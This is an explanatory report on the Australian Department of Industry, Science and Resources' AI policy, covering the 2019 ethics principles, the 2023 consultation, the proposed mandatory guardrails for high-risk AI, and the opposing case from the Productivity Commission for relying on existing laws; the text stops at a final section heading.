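# Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources and its policy on safe and responsible AI

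## The department and the 2023 consultation on safe and responsible AI

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) is the Australian federal department in charge of industry policy, science programs and the resources sector. From 2019 to the end of 2025 it also led national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). It published voluntary ethics principles, consulted the public on regulation and proposed binding duties for some uses of AI. The government later dropped the proposed duties. All of this work concerned whether Australia needs binding rules made specifically for AI or can rely on its existing laws with some added guidance.

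### What the department can and cannot do

DISR advises a minister, runs programs and publishes guidance, but does not enforce AI law. *Announcing our 2026–30 corporate plan* lists the department's three key activities as growing businesses and industries, investing in science and technology, and supporting the resources sector. Regulation is not among them, which helps explain why DISR often presents safety in its AI papers as a condition for getting firms to use AI.

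Other departments are responsible for the laws that already apply to AI. In its submission to the *Online Safety Act Review* (2024), an inquiry into Australia's law on harmful online content, DISR said it coordinated AI safety work across government while each portfolio remained responsible for its own legislation. It worked with the Attorney-General's Department on privacy and copyright, the communications department on misinformation and online harms, and Home Affairs on cyber security. DISR could therefore draft a scheme for the whole economy, but the rest of the government had to agree before any of it became law.

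Ed Husic held the portfolio from 1 June 2022 to 12 May 2025 and oversaw the consultation and the proposal for binding rules. Tim Ayres replaced him after Labor won the 2025 election. According to Information Age's *Ayres urges Australia to lean in to AI*, Ayres planned to concentrate on using AI to raise productivity and living standards, and to work closely with unions. Riley, in *Ayres on Australia's plan for economy-wide AI capability*, reported that Ayres also wanted access to powerful data centres and would divide the work with an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton.

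### Ethics principles and an action plan, 2019 to 2021

The government set aside money for an AI ethics framework in its 2018–19 budget. The department, then called the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science, paid for a discussion paper by Data61, the data and digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO. In that paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019) drew on case studies, such as a Houston school district that used an automated system to assess teachers and in some cases fire them. They proposed eight principles, under which an AI system must produce more benefit than cost, do no harm, obey the law, protect privacy, treat people fairly, be open about its use and allow people to challenge its decisions. Identifiable people should also be accountable for its effects. To put the principles into practice, they added a toolkit that included impact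 assessments, outside review and regular monitoring. They also noted that many of the AI products used in Australia come from abroad, and that local rules have limited influence on foreign developers.

After public comment the department published *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) on 7 November of that year. There were again eight:

- human, societal and environmental wellbeing
- human-centred values
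- fairness
- privacy protection and security
- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
- contestability, meaning a timely way to challenge an AI system's use or results
- accountability

The department's principles no longer had separate headings for legal compliance and "do no harm". Their wording was also softer. Data61 used "must" in seven of its eight principles, while the department used "should" throughout, which suited a voluntary document. Computerworld's *Banks, Telstra, Microsoft sign up AI ethics trial* reported that two large banks, the telecommunications company Telstra, Microsoft and the smaller firm Flamingo AI had agreed to try out the principles.

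In June 2021 the department, by then called the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, published *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2021), which aimed to make Australia a world leader in "trusted, secure and responsible AI". Three of its four focus areas dealt with business adoption, skilled workers and the use of AI on national problems. The fourth covered responsible AI, including further work on the ethics principles. In *Action plan positions Australia to be a global leader in artificial intelligence*, the then minister, Christian Porter, put the new funding at A$124.1 million, with A$53.8 million for a National AI Centre, A$33.7 million for pilot projects with business, A$24.7 million for graduate training and A$12 million for regional grants. Those four items account for the whole sum, so the ethics principles had no separate funding item.

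The National AI Centre opened in December 2021 inside CSIRO's Data61. In *The National Artificial Intelligence Centre is launched*, the department said the centre's purpose was to coordinate the country's AI expertise and help small and medium firms adopt the technology. The centre moved from CSIRO into DISR on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*. By then it had also taken on writing safety guidance for business, so it was both promoting AI and advising firms on using it safely.

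### The 2023 consultation

In a briefing to its minister, which it later released, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) dated the government's consultation on AI regulation back to March 2022, before Husic took office. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022, which brought what had been a specialist subject to public attention. In February 2023, at Husic's request, the National Science and Technology Council commissioned a quick expert report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

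Bell, Burgess and colleagues (2023) delivered the *Rapid Response Information Report* the following month. It examined the opportunities and risks that large language models, and similar models that also handle images and sound, would bring over two, five and ten years, and what other advanced economies had done since ChatGPT appeared. In its summary of the report, the Australian Council of Learned Academies, which had convened it, said that forecasting the opportunities a decade out was "almost impossible", though the known risks were clearer. A few organisations, mostly in the United States and China, did much of the work on these models and disclosed little about it. Bell and colleagues saw this concentration as a risk for Australia, and asked whether the country had enough computing power, skilled people and suitable regulation.

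Husic released the report on 1 June 2023 together with DISR's discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. In his launch statement, *Safe and responsible AI*, he called the task "a balancing act". The department wanted to find gaps in existing law and voluntary schemes, but it also had an economic motive. Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023) points to the discussion paper's concern that Australian organisations were slow to adopt AI.

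DISR put 20 questions to the public, which Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023) reprints in full. Some were about definitions or risks that existing regulation missed. Others dealt with approaches taken overseas, coordination within government, transparency, and whether Australia should ban some uses outright, such as social scoring and certain kinds of facial recognition. The last seven concerned a "risk-based approach", under which more dangerous uses of AI carry greater legal duties. DISR asked how such a scheme could handle general-purpose AI, meaning models with many different uses. It also asked whether the scheme should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether it should cover developers (the organisations that build AI), deployers (those that use it to provide a product or service) or both.

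The department offered a draft with three levels of risk, which Mondaq's *Calculated risk* describes as modelled on the European Union's scheme. Low-risk uses had limited, reversible or brief effects. Medium-risk uses had continuing effects that were hard to undo. High-risk uses had "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" impacts, and the department gave surgical robots and the real-time decisions of self-driving cars as examples.

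Submissions were originally due by 26 July, but the consultation ran until 4 August. DISR received over 500 of them and heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables. Individuals writing for themselves sent about 20% of the submissions, the largest share of any group. Participants chose to take part, so the figures measure interest and cannot be treated as a poll of the population.

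The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) read a sample of the 448 published submissions and found general support for a risk-based approach, including from Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. There was less agreement about the law itself. National Australia Bank wanted the government to work through existing statutes and legislate only where a material gap remained. CSIRO proposed seven measures that needed no regulation, including a national test environment for responsible AI. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a university research centre, asked who would classify risks, since some parties would gain by understating their own. It added that some harms from AI had no legal remedy. Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* opposed both voluntary and co-regulatory models.

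A few submitters thought the department had framed the problem wrongly. The Gradient Institute, a research body that works on responsible AI, objected that the draft would not target controls at the specific risks of each application. It also pointed out that the proposal did not address the new public-safety risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Safe and Responsible AI*, the advocacy group GAP urged the government to acknowledge catastrophic and even existential risks. OpenAI, a frontier company, recommended voluntary commitments for the time being, followed by registration and licensing for future generations of foundation models. The government turned to similar rules for frontier companies three years later.

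### The interim response of January 2024

The government responded to the consultation on 17 January 2024. In its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), it accepted that existing law did not fully deal with the risks. The main weakness was that current laws did too little to prevent harm. DISR explained the reasoning a few months later in its online safety submission. Consumer law, for instance, mostly offers redress after the harm, but an AI system can hurt many people before a regulator acts, and someone who does not know that AI was involved may never complain.

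Submitters named at least ten areas of law that might need updating or clarifying. It was unclear, for example, whether a person who makes a deepfake could be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct, or what remedies creators had if developers trained models on their work. Near the start of its response, the government wrote that the framework "likely" fell short on known risks, but it later dropped the qualifier, so it is hard to tell how firmly it held this view.

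Submitters broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for AI systems capable of causing harm, but they disagreed about what should replace them. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act.

The government planned to concentrate on high-risk settings, where harm could be difficult or impossible to reverse, and leave low-risk uses "largely unimpeded". For high-risk settings, it would consider mandatory guardrails, DISR's term for duties on organisations that develop or deploy AI. These covered testing, transparency and accountability. Testing meant checks before and after release, possibly by independent experts, and continuing audits. Transparency included labels on AI-generated content and public reporting on a system's limits and training data. For accountability, the government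 suggested compulsory training and naming people responsible for safety. Husic also mentioned possible certification in *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*.

The promised actions were these:

| Aim | What the government undertook to do |
|---|---|
| Prevent harm | Consult on the case for mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings, and on their form, using existing requirements where there are some |
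| | Ask the National AI Centre to write a voluntary AI Safety Standard with industry |
| | Begin work with industry on voluntary labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material in high-risk settings |
| | Set up a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails |
| Strengthen existing laws | Consider submitters' suggestions for further changes, on top of reforms to privacy, online safety and misinformation law |
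| Work with other countries | Carry out its commitments under the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI safety that Australia, the EU and 27 other countries signed in November 2023, and support an international scientific report on frontier AI |
| | Help shape global AI governance and look for ways to support safe use in the region |
| | Look for ways to involve more Australian experts in setting technical standards |
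| | Follow other countries' rules and keep Australia's compatible with them |
| Gain the benefits | Explore further support for AI development and adoption, including whether Australia needs an AI investment plan |

Few of these bound the government to a result. It committed to a standard, an expert group and another consultation, but promised only to consider or explore much of the rest. The wording varied even on guardrails. In one passage the government's immediate focus was on "what" mandatory safeguards would be appropriate, and in another on "whether" they were appropriate at all. Husic was firmer in public, saying the government had heard "loud and clear" that Australians wanted stronger guardrails for higher-risk AI.

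The government gave frontier models less attention. It recognised that they might need their own obligations and that Australian applications could contain models built overseas. For the moment, it looked to international partners to develop safety mechanisms and testing.

### Expert advice and money before September 2024

The temporary AI Expert Group first met on 2 February 2024, and its term ran to 30 June. *New artificial intelligence expert group* (Husic, 2024) named twelve members. Six came mainly from law, rights and the governance of technology: Terri Janke, Angus Lang, Jeannie Paterson, Ed Santow, Nicolas Suzor and Kimberlee Weatherall. The others were Bronwyn Fox, CSIRO's chief scientist; Aurélie Jacquet, who chaired the national AI standards committee; the AI researchers Simon Lucey and Toby Walsh; Peta Wyeth, who studies how people interact with computers; and Bill Simpson-Young,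 head of the Gradient Institute.

At least half of the expert group's members worked at organisations that had made submissions in 2023, including ADM+S and the Gradient Institute. Nobody on Husic's list was from a large technology company. Cyber Daily's *Australian government stands up new expert AI group* (2024) reported that the opposition called the group a "missed opportunity".

The reference group's task was also narrower than the question in the discussion paper. Under the terms of reference, quoted in Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), the group was to advise on "options for mandatory guardrails". It had to work out how to define high risk, which duties to impose, and what form the law should take, from amendments to existing laws to an Australian AI Act. It was not asked whether Australia needed guardrails, so its work is weak evidence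 on that question.

DISR itself had become more definite by June 2024. In the online safety submission, it reported an "overwhelming view from stakeholders" that voluntary compliance was no longer sufficient for high-risk AI. It called the turn towards preventing harm a "seismic shift" in how governments regulate technology.

The money was modest. In the 2024–25 budget the government announced $39.9 million over five years for safe and responsible AI. The Australian Government's *Budget Paper No. 2* divides it into three parts:

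- $21.6 million over four years for a reshaped National AI Centre and an AI advisory body inside DISR, which would carry on the Expert Group's role permanently
- $15.7 million over two years for analysis and the coordination of AI policy, including reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law
- $2.6 million over three years for national security risks

Much of this funding was not new. DISR described the $21.6 million as "repurposing", and two departments would cover part of the cost from existing resources, according to the budget paper. The yearly payments in the paper's table, some of them negative, add up to a net increase in spending of $15.7 million over the five years, which matches the amount for policy work and legal reviews. The Australian Computer Society, the professional body for the technology sector, welcomed the funding but said much more was needed, according to Information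 Age's *Profound disappointment over budget's AI funding*.

### Three approaches

In September 2024, DISR opened the consultation that the government had promised in January, proposing ten guardrails for all high-risk AI that would bind developers and deployers in any part of the economy. The government later abandoned this approach and chose to rely on existing laws and voluntary guidance, the position it took in the *National AI Plan* that Ayres and Charlton released in December 2025. In 2026 it returned to binding duties, but only for frontier companies, with a new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department coordinating the work.

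## The case for mandatory guardrails on all high-risk AI

On 5 September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) set out its ten guardrails in full in a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which has the same main title as the 2023 discussion paper. In the proposals paper, DISR called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The consultation closed on 4 October. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October.

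DISR gave several reasons why AI might need its own rules. An AI system can make decisions with no person involved at any stage and produce results that nobody can trace, but many existing laws assume that a human made the decision. These laws also tend to put duties on the business using a system, even when only the developer could have found or fixed the fault. An injured person may struggle to prove what went wrong.

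### Two routes to "high-risk"

The first route covers AI with a known or foreseeable use. An organisation would judge that use against six principles, which direct it to consider:

- (a) unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person
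- (d) harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law
- (f) the severity and extent of the harms in (a) to (e)

The first five principles describe kinds of harm. Under principle (f), an organisation would assess those harms by asking how many people they could reach, how intense and likely they are, whether some groups would suffer more than others, and how well the organisation's safeguards work. DISR wanted organisations to weigh all six principles together, and it set no score or cut-off.

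The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) both list high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. DISR preferred to define high risk by principles, because a list can include harmless uses in a sensitive field and miss new high-risk ones. But it asked the public whether a list would be clearer, and repeated its 2023 question about banning some uses. It proposed to treat defence and national security separately.

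The second route is for general-purpose AI, which DISR defined by a model's versatility, borrowing from AIDA. Nobody can foresee every use of such a model, so an assessment based on intended use will miss some of the danger. DISR argued that by the time a particular harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it. The paper is inconsistent about the category's scope, first limiting it to "advanced, highly-capable" models but later proposing guardrails for all general-purpose models.

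### The ten guardrails

DISR divided responsibilities between developers and deployers according to who is best placed to control each risk. A developer knows how it trained a model, and a deployer knows where and on whom it is using the system.

| Guardrail | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish its governance policies, roles and compliance strategy, and document staff training | Publish its own process, including who oversees the system in use |
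| 2. Risk management | Identify risks using the high-risk principles and reduce them | Follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks of its own use and watch for new ones |
| 3. Data and security | Check the quality and origin of training and test data, and store it securely | Do the same for any data it adds |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test the model against suitable measures, then keep monitoring and refining the system | Monitor the system in operation |
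| 5. Human oversight | Build in ways for people to understand the system and intervene | Train the people who oversee it |
| 6. Informing people | Make it possible to label AI-generated content, where technically feasible | Tell people when AI helps decide about them or is talking to them, and try to label AI content |
| 7. Challenge | None listed | Set up a way for affected people to complain |
| 8. Sharing information | Explain the system's abilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
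| 9. Records | Document data, design, training and tests | Keep records of deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show before deployment that the system meets the guardrails | Possibly obtain a new assessment after retraining or other significant changes |

Some duties would apply only to general-purpose models. Their developers would have to do adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke dangerous behaviour from the model. Anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous abilities would also have to disclose the training run to the Australian government.

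DISR had not decided whether developers could assess their own conformity with the guardrails or would need an outside body or a regulator to do it. It acknowledged that record-keeping could be a heavy burden on small firms and suggested letting them keep less detailed records.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) came out on the same day. Its first nine guardrails closely match the mandatory ones. The tenth replaces conformity assessment with stakeholder engagement, in which an organisation finds out who its AI affects and what they need, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. The voluntary standard therefore doesn't lead to a certificate, although the department presented the record-keeping and testing as preparation for one.

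The standard is also meant for every organisation, whatever the risk. It mostly advises deployers, because DISR had heard that they needed the most help, and leaves detailed guidance for developers to a later version. It includes advice on what to put in contracts with AI suppliers. It often uses the word "must", but DISR's *The 10 guardrails* confirms that it creates no new legal duties.

DISR aligned the standard with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and with a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ISO/IEC 42001 covers areas such as assigning responsibility, assessing impacts and documenting systems. A firm can do all of this and still use a biased tool, so following the standard cannot replace testing the tool. On its web page for the standard, the department told businesses that complying with it would mean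 complying with international laws. Alignment with two voluntary documents cannot guarantee that.

### An invented example: screening 10,000 job applicants

In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 10,000 job applications, 6,000 from men and 4,000 from women. It uses an AI tool that scores each application and rejects all but 1,000 before anyone reads them. The tool shortlists 720 men (12%) and 280 women (7%). If it had shortlisted women at the same rate as men, 480 women would have gone through, 200 more than did.

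Principle (a) applies because the tool may discriminate by sex, and its scores could also disadvantage people by race, age or disability. Principle (b) applies only weakly, since a rejection may cause distress but seldom endangers anyone's health. Principle (c) applies strongly because DISR gives recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant effect on a person. Principle (d) also applies if the gap between men and women is a pattern rather than chance. Principle (e) matters little for a single employer, but it would matter more if hundreds bought the same tool.

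The remaining factors are severity and extent. Losing one job opportunity is usually less serious than a physical injury, but the tool affects 10,000 people, most of whom will never learn why they failed. DISR also concluded that an automated CV scanner that determines whether someone is suitable for a job would be high-risk.

The guardrails would then require work from both companies. The developer would check whether its training data represented the people likely to apply, and test whether the tool gave similar scores to equally qualified men and women. The gap in shortlisting rates would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove discrimination by itself, because the two groups might differ in relevant experience. The developer would also have to tell the employer about the tool's known weaknesses and complete a conformity assessment before the tool went into use.

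The employer would tell applicants that AI was helping to decide, give them a way to complain, and train staff to question the scores. Human oversight would be harder, because spending two minutes on each of the 9,000 rejected applications would take 300 hours and cancel much of the saving. DISR allowed for this. Where real-time involvement is impractical, a person must be able to review the results and reverse a decision. The employer would also monitor the shortlists and report the gap to the developer.

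An employer that retrained the tool on its own past hiring decisions might count as a developer. DISR's draft definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts a model, and the department asked how much a deployer should be able to change before taking on a developer's larger set of duties.

A tool that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance records makes no judgement about anyone's suitability, and staff can check the result against the hours they worked. DISR considered such a tool unlikely to be high-risk, so the employer would have no guardrail duties for this use, though employment and privacy law would still apply. DISR thought rostering software "could be" high-risk, for example if it ignored an employee's caring duties and made it harder for that person to work.

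### Three ways to write the law

DISR offered three legal forms for the guardrails and listed benefits and limitations for each.

| Option | How it would work | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sector by sector | Departments add guardrails to the laws they already administer | Businesses know the laws and regulators; less duplication for firms in one sector; government can learn as it goes and fit rules to their setting | Definitions may differ; some regulators may lack the skills, money or interest; duties before release are possible only where existing law allows them; reform may be slow |
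| 2. Framework law | One Act defines high-risk AI and the guardrails, which take effect when other laws refer to them; existing regulators enforce them | Shared definitions; fewer loopholes; familiar regulators; easier alignment with other countries | Gaps in regulators' powers remain; duties may not reach developers; many departments must change their laws at about the same time |
| 3. An AI Act | One Act creates enforceable duties under an independent AI regulator, either new or existing | The same duties and enforcement everywhere; reaches developers; builds expertise; closest to the EU and Canadian approaches | May duplicate existing law; regulators must coordinate; finding or creating the regulator takes time and money |

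In the hypothetical employer's case, the choice would largely determine whether the developer had any duties. Under the first option, a regulator could pursue the employer for discrimination, but the company that built the tool might not have to test it. A framework law would leave the same gap wherever the existing Act did not cover developers. An AI Act would bind both companies from the start.

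DISR's analysis leaned towards the third option, an AI Act, though the department did not name a preference. It expected sector-by-sector reform to worsen existing gaps, but thought good drafting could solve most of the problems with an AI Act. It did not estimate the cost of any option.

The proposal borrowed heavily from abroad. DISR took much of its approach to data, records, monitoring after release and conformity assessment from the EU AI Act. It based the accountability duty and the definition of general-purpose AI on AIDA. AIDA was also the closer model for an Australian Act, because it left out areas such as medical devices that other laws already regulated. Australia has no national charter of rights like the EU's, so principle (a) had to rely on discrimination laws and international treaties.

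DISR argued that matching these laws would make compliance easier for firms working across borders. That argument has since weakened somewhat. AIDA lapsed when Canada's Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The EU kept its Act but delayed the duties for high-risk systems, the part closest to DISR's proposal. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

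### What supporters argued

Supporters' main argument, which also underlay the interim response, was that preventing harm is better than compensating people for it. DISR now added the precedent of medicines and medical devices, which companies can sell in Australia only after meeting safety requirements. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Law Council of Australia called the proposals paper "thoughtfully prepared" and noted its premise that current law may not adequately remedy some harms. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), Angus, Bailo and 11 other academics agreed that neither the laws nor the systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose.

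The Australian Human Rights Commission had argued for AI centred on human rights in its 2023 submission, which DISR cited several times. One example from the submission was software that systematically marked down women applying for engineering jobs. The commission was concerned that such systems can reproduce old discrimination on a large scale and make it harder to see. Many of the paper's other examples came from overseas, including a wrongful arrest in the United States after a false facial recognition match. These examples show that the harms are real, but provide little evidence of how common they are in Australia or how often Australian law fails to deal with them.

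Supporters also wanted the same duties in every sector. A bank, a hospital and a retailer might all buy one hiring tool, and a rejected applicant's protection should not depend on which regulator oversees the buyer. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence took this view in late November 2024. The first of the 13 recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) was for a dedicated law covering the whole economy, in line with DISR's third option. The committee also recommended:

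- defining high-risk AI by principles, with a list of examples that is not exhaustive
- putting general-purpose models, including large language models, on that list
- making sure the definition covers AI that affects people's rights at work
- extending work health and safety law to the risks of AI in workplaces
- giving people a right to meaningful information about how largely automated decisions are made

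Other recommendations dealt with copyright, support for Australian AI and the growth of AI infrastructure. Two Coalition senators dissented. The finance workers' union FSU backed the dedicated law, according to FST Media's *FSU backs Senate Committee's key AI enforcement recommendations*. The union also welcomed a recommendation it had campaigned for, on consulting workers and their organisations. For unions, mandatory guardrails offered staff protection from the effects of technology chosen by their employers.

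The committee's support showed that the proposal had political backing beyond DISR. But the committee's account of the gaps in regulation (Australian Senate, 2024) was not fully independent evidence, because part of it came from DISR's own submission.

DISR's third argument was that low public confidence was slowing the use of AI, and that clear duties would reassure customers and give businesses certainty. Allens' *Moving towards responsible AI* (2024) cites an index in which 78% of organisations believed they were following the ethics principles, but only 29% had matching practices in place. This is some evidence for the complaint that voluntary rules are not enough, but it does not establish that binding rules would close the gap, or that people would then use AI more. DISR offered no example of a country where that had happened.

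Safety advocates were more concerned with the most capable models. Good Ancestors Policy, an advocacy group, told the Senate inquiry that Australia's commitments as a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration included developing policies on frontier risks and tools for safety research. The declaration recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Mandatory Guardrails*, a commentary, welcomed DISR's acknowledgement of catastrophic harm, including through weapons, and found the proposal much more mature than the 2023 paper. These concerns are a good reason to test frontier models, but they give little reason to regulate a company's hiring software.

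### Where the line becomes difficult

The principles work well for clear cases such as the CV scanner and the payroll tool. For the rostering software, two careful employers could disagree about whether it is high-risk, and each would be judging its own system. Principle (f) adds to the problem because it counts existing safeguards. An employer could decide that its tool was low-risk because its bias controls worked, and so avoid the duty to test those controls. DISR could have prevented this by requiring organisations to assess the risk before taking any safeguards into account.

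The Senate committee's combination of principles and a list would settle the common cases. Employers would know that hiring tools were covered, and the principles could still cover new uses. But the list would need exceptions, because recruitment departments also use AI for harmless tasks such as arranging interview times. The EU AI Act has exceptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, and DISR was considering something similar. Businesses using AI in ways not on the list would still be uncertain whether the guardrails applied to them.

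General-purpose models are a bigger problem, because the proposed definition depends on how versatile a model is, regardless of how capable it is. A small model that summarises emails and translates menus would qualify, as would the most powerful system on the market. The committee added to the confusion by listing these models as high-risk "uses", although a model is not a use. Its chair, the Labor senator Tony Sheldon, wanted the list to cover ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, according to Startup Daily's *Australian politicians want OpenAI and other artificial intelligence platforms like Meta's Llama*. If the payroll tool ran on one of these models, the model's developer would have to meet the guardrails even if the tool itself remained low-risk.

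The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* also raised concerns about the definitions and asked for clarity. DISR distinguished a model, the underlying engine, from a system, the product built around it, but described general-purpose models as systems in the same part of its proposal paper. The distinction matters for deciding who has which duty, because a model developer can run adversarial tests but cannot know every group that a customer's product will affect.

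DISR asked whether a technical threshold would be better, and suggested 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS. Its glossary defines FLOPS as operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, whereas the EU and US thresholds are based on the total operations used to train a model. A threshold based on that total would exclude most small models and be fairly easy to check. But it would miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently, so DISR raised the possibility of also using advice from a scientific panel.

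The EU takes a middle course, setting basic duties for general-purpose models and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk". DISR described this arrangement and asked whether Australia might need different guardrails for different models. Tiered rules would fit the department's reasoning better than a single rule, since the danger of unforeseen abilities is greatest in the most capable models.

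## The case for existing laws and voluntary guidance

Opponents of a dedicated AI law argue that most of the harm people fear from AI is already illegal. An employer that turns down applicants because they are women, for example, breaks Australian discrimination law whether a manager or software screened them. Opponents also argue that the regulators who enforce existing laws know their own industries, and that a second set of duties would add costs, slow adoption and leave a small market with different rules from its trading partners.

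### The Productivity Commission's argument

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, has made the fullest version of this case. Its interim report of August 2025, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, made three draft recommendations on AI regulation: that the government finish its reviews of gaps in existing law, use AI-specific rules only as a last resort, and pause work on the guardrails until the reviews were complete. The government had already dropped the guardrails by the time the Commission's final report (2025) came out under the same title in December. The Commission welcomed the decision and kept the first two recommendations.

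An agency first asks how people use AI in its field and whether that use makes serious harm more likely. It then checks whether current law covers the extra risk, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement. If it does not, the agency amends that law or writes a new one that applies to any technology. It should propose a rule specific to AI only as a "last resort", if none of these measures would work.

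The Commission preferred technology-neutral laws because a rule about AI may not cover the same harm done by other means, and can go out of date. Its model was a 2024 change to the Criminal Code, which made it an offence to share sexual images of someone without consent, whether real or deepfake. It also gave cars as a counterexample. They must meet Australian design standards before import because general laws would not deal adequately with defects. Supporters of the guardrails wanted checks before release for much the same reason, so part of the disagreement is over whether high-risk AI is more like a car or an ordinary business tool.

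The Commission thought the guardrails worked well as voluntary guidance, but had three objections to making them compulsory:

- They would apply to every high-risk use, without first checking what existing law already did.
- They could treat common tools such as ChatGPT as inherently high-risk.
- They regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, and so did not directly prevent harm.

The first objection is the most persuasive, since makers of medical devices already meet similar requirements and would gain little from meeting them twice. The third is weaker because the medical device rules are also partly about process, and the Commission did not suggest removing them.

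It presented a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, as a template for other agencies. The TGA found its law "largely appropriate" for AI, but called for further review in many of its findings.

The Commission said Australia should generally follow international rules on AI, but it found no such rules to follow. It sorted the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, by their AI laws in December 2025. Members with no AI-specific law produced 49% of the group's GDP, those with narrow laws 16% and those with broad laws 35%. This undercuts DISR's argument that the guardrails would bring Australia into line with other countries, but it also means Australia would have been far from alone in having a broad law.

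### Where the A$116 billion comes from

The Commission estimated that AI would probably add at least A$116 billion to Australia's GDP over the next decade. It started from work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of the economy that AI will affect by the productivity gain in that share. The result is the gain in multifactor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital.

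| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that share | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the whole economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The 70% is the midpoint between two assumptions about the share of tasks for which AI would be cost-effective, 50% if firms built their own tools and 90% if they bought ready-made ones. Both estimates assume that AI saves 21.5% of the labour in affected tasks. Acemoglu counted only the labour savings, while the Commission assumed that half of all uses would also save equipment and office space.

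Dividing 2.3% by labour's share of national income (53%) gives a labour productivity gain of about 4.3%. The Commission applied this to one year's GDP, about A$2.67 trillion, to reach A$116 billion. The figure is therefore best read as the amount by which annual output would be higher after ten years of gains.

UTS's *Australia can adopt a third way on artificial intelligence* (2025) pointed out that Acemoglu was much less optimistic. The Commission explained why it disagreed with him, and noted that its own figure could be too low because most of the evidence on tasks came from older AI models. The larger problem is how people use the figure, which estimates the effect of AI. The Commission acknowledged that it could not directly estimate the effect of AI regulation.

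If the guardrails had cut the share of tasks where AI is profitable from 70% to 65%, the same formula would give about A$108 billion, a loss of A$8 billion. Nobody has shown that the guardrails would have had an effect of that size. The share could have risen if clear rules made people trust AI more, as DISR expected.

The Commission cited the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as evidence that regulation is costly. Studies found that venture investment in European technology fell by 24% relative to the United States, and that the number of new apps entering the global market halved. The Commission cautioned that most of this evidence was short-term. The GDPR also covers personal data in general, while the guardrails were mainly for high-risk AI, so the comparison shows that a badly designed law can be expensive but is weak evidence of what the guardrails would have cost.

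### Business groups and the Coalition senators

Amazon, the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council of Australia and National Australia Bank were among those that asked the Commission to put the gap reviews before any mandatory rules. According to People Matters, the Business Council also cited the EU and Canada to argue that early regulation could hurt investment. Westpac objected to duplication because banks already follow extensive rules, many of which apply when they use AI.

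Some companies were more worried about not knowing what the rules would be. The Australian Information Industry Association described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment. The software company MYOB wanted to know what had happened to the guardrails, when they might start and who would be liable. Montu, a health company, feared overreach but said that having no clear regulation "creates risks of its own". Either passing a law or abandoning the idea could have addressed these complaints.

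Unions, child safety groups and AI safety advocates opposed the delay. As a compromise, the Human Technology Institute, a university research centre, proposed that the government review existing laws and develop the guardrails at the same time. The Commission rejected this because the people designing the guardrails would not know which gaps to fill.

The Coalition senators on the Senate's AI committee, McGrath and Reynolds, had reached a similar position nine months before the Commission's interim report. In their *Dissenting report*, they were open to an AI Act only for gaps that changes to existing laws could not fill. They also opposed treating all AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk. But they called the government's failure to act on known weaknesses in the law "a disgrace".

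McGrath and Reynolds relied partly on the Governance Institute of Australia, which had recommended reviewing existing laws. In 2025 the Commission listed the same institute among those who disagreed with delaying the guardrails. Participants in the debate often failed to distinguish between wanting a review first and wanting no AI law.

### How the government dropped the guardrails

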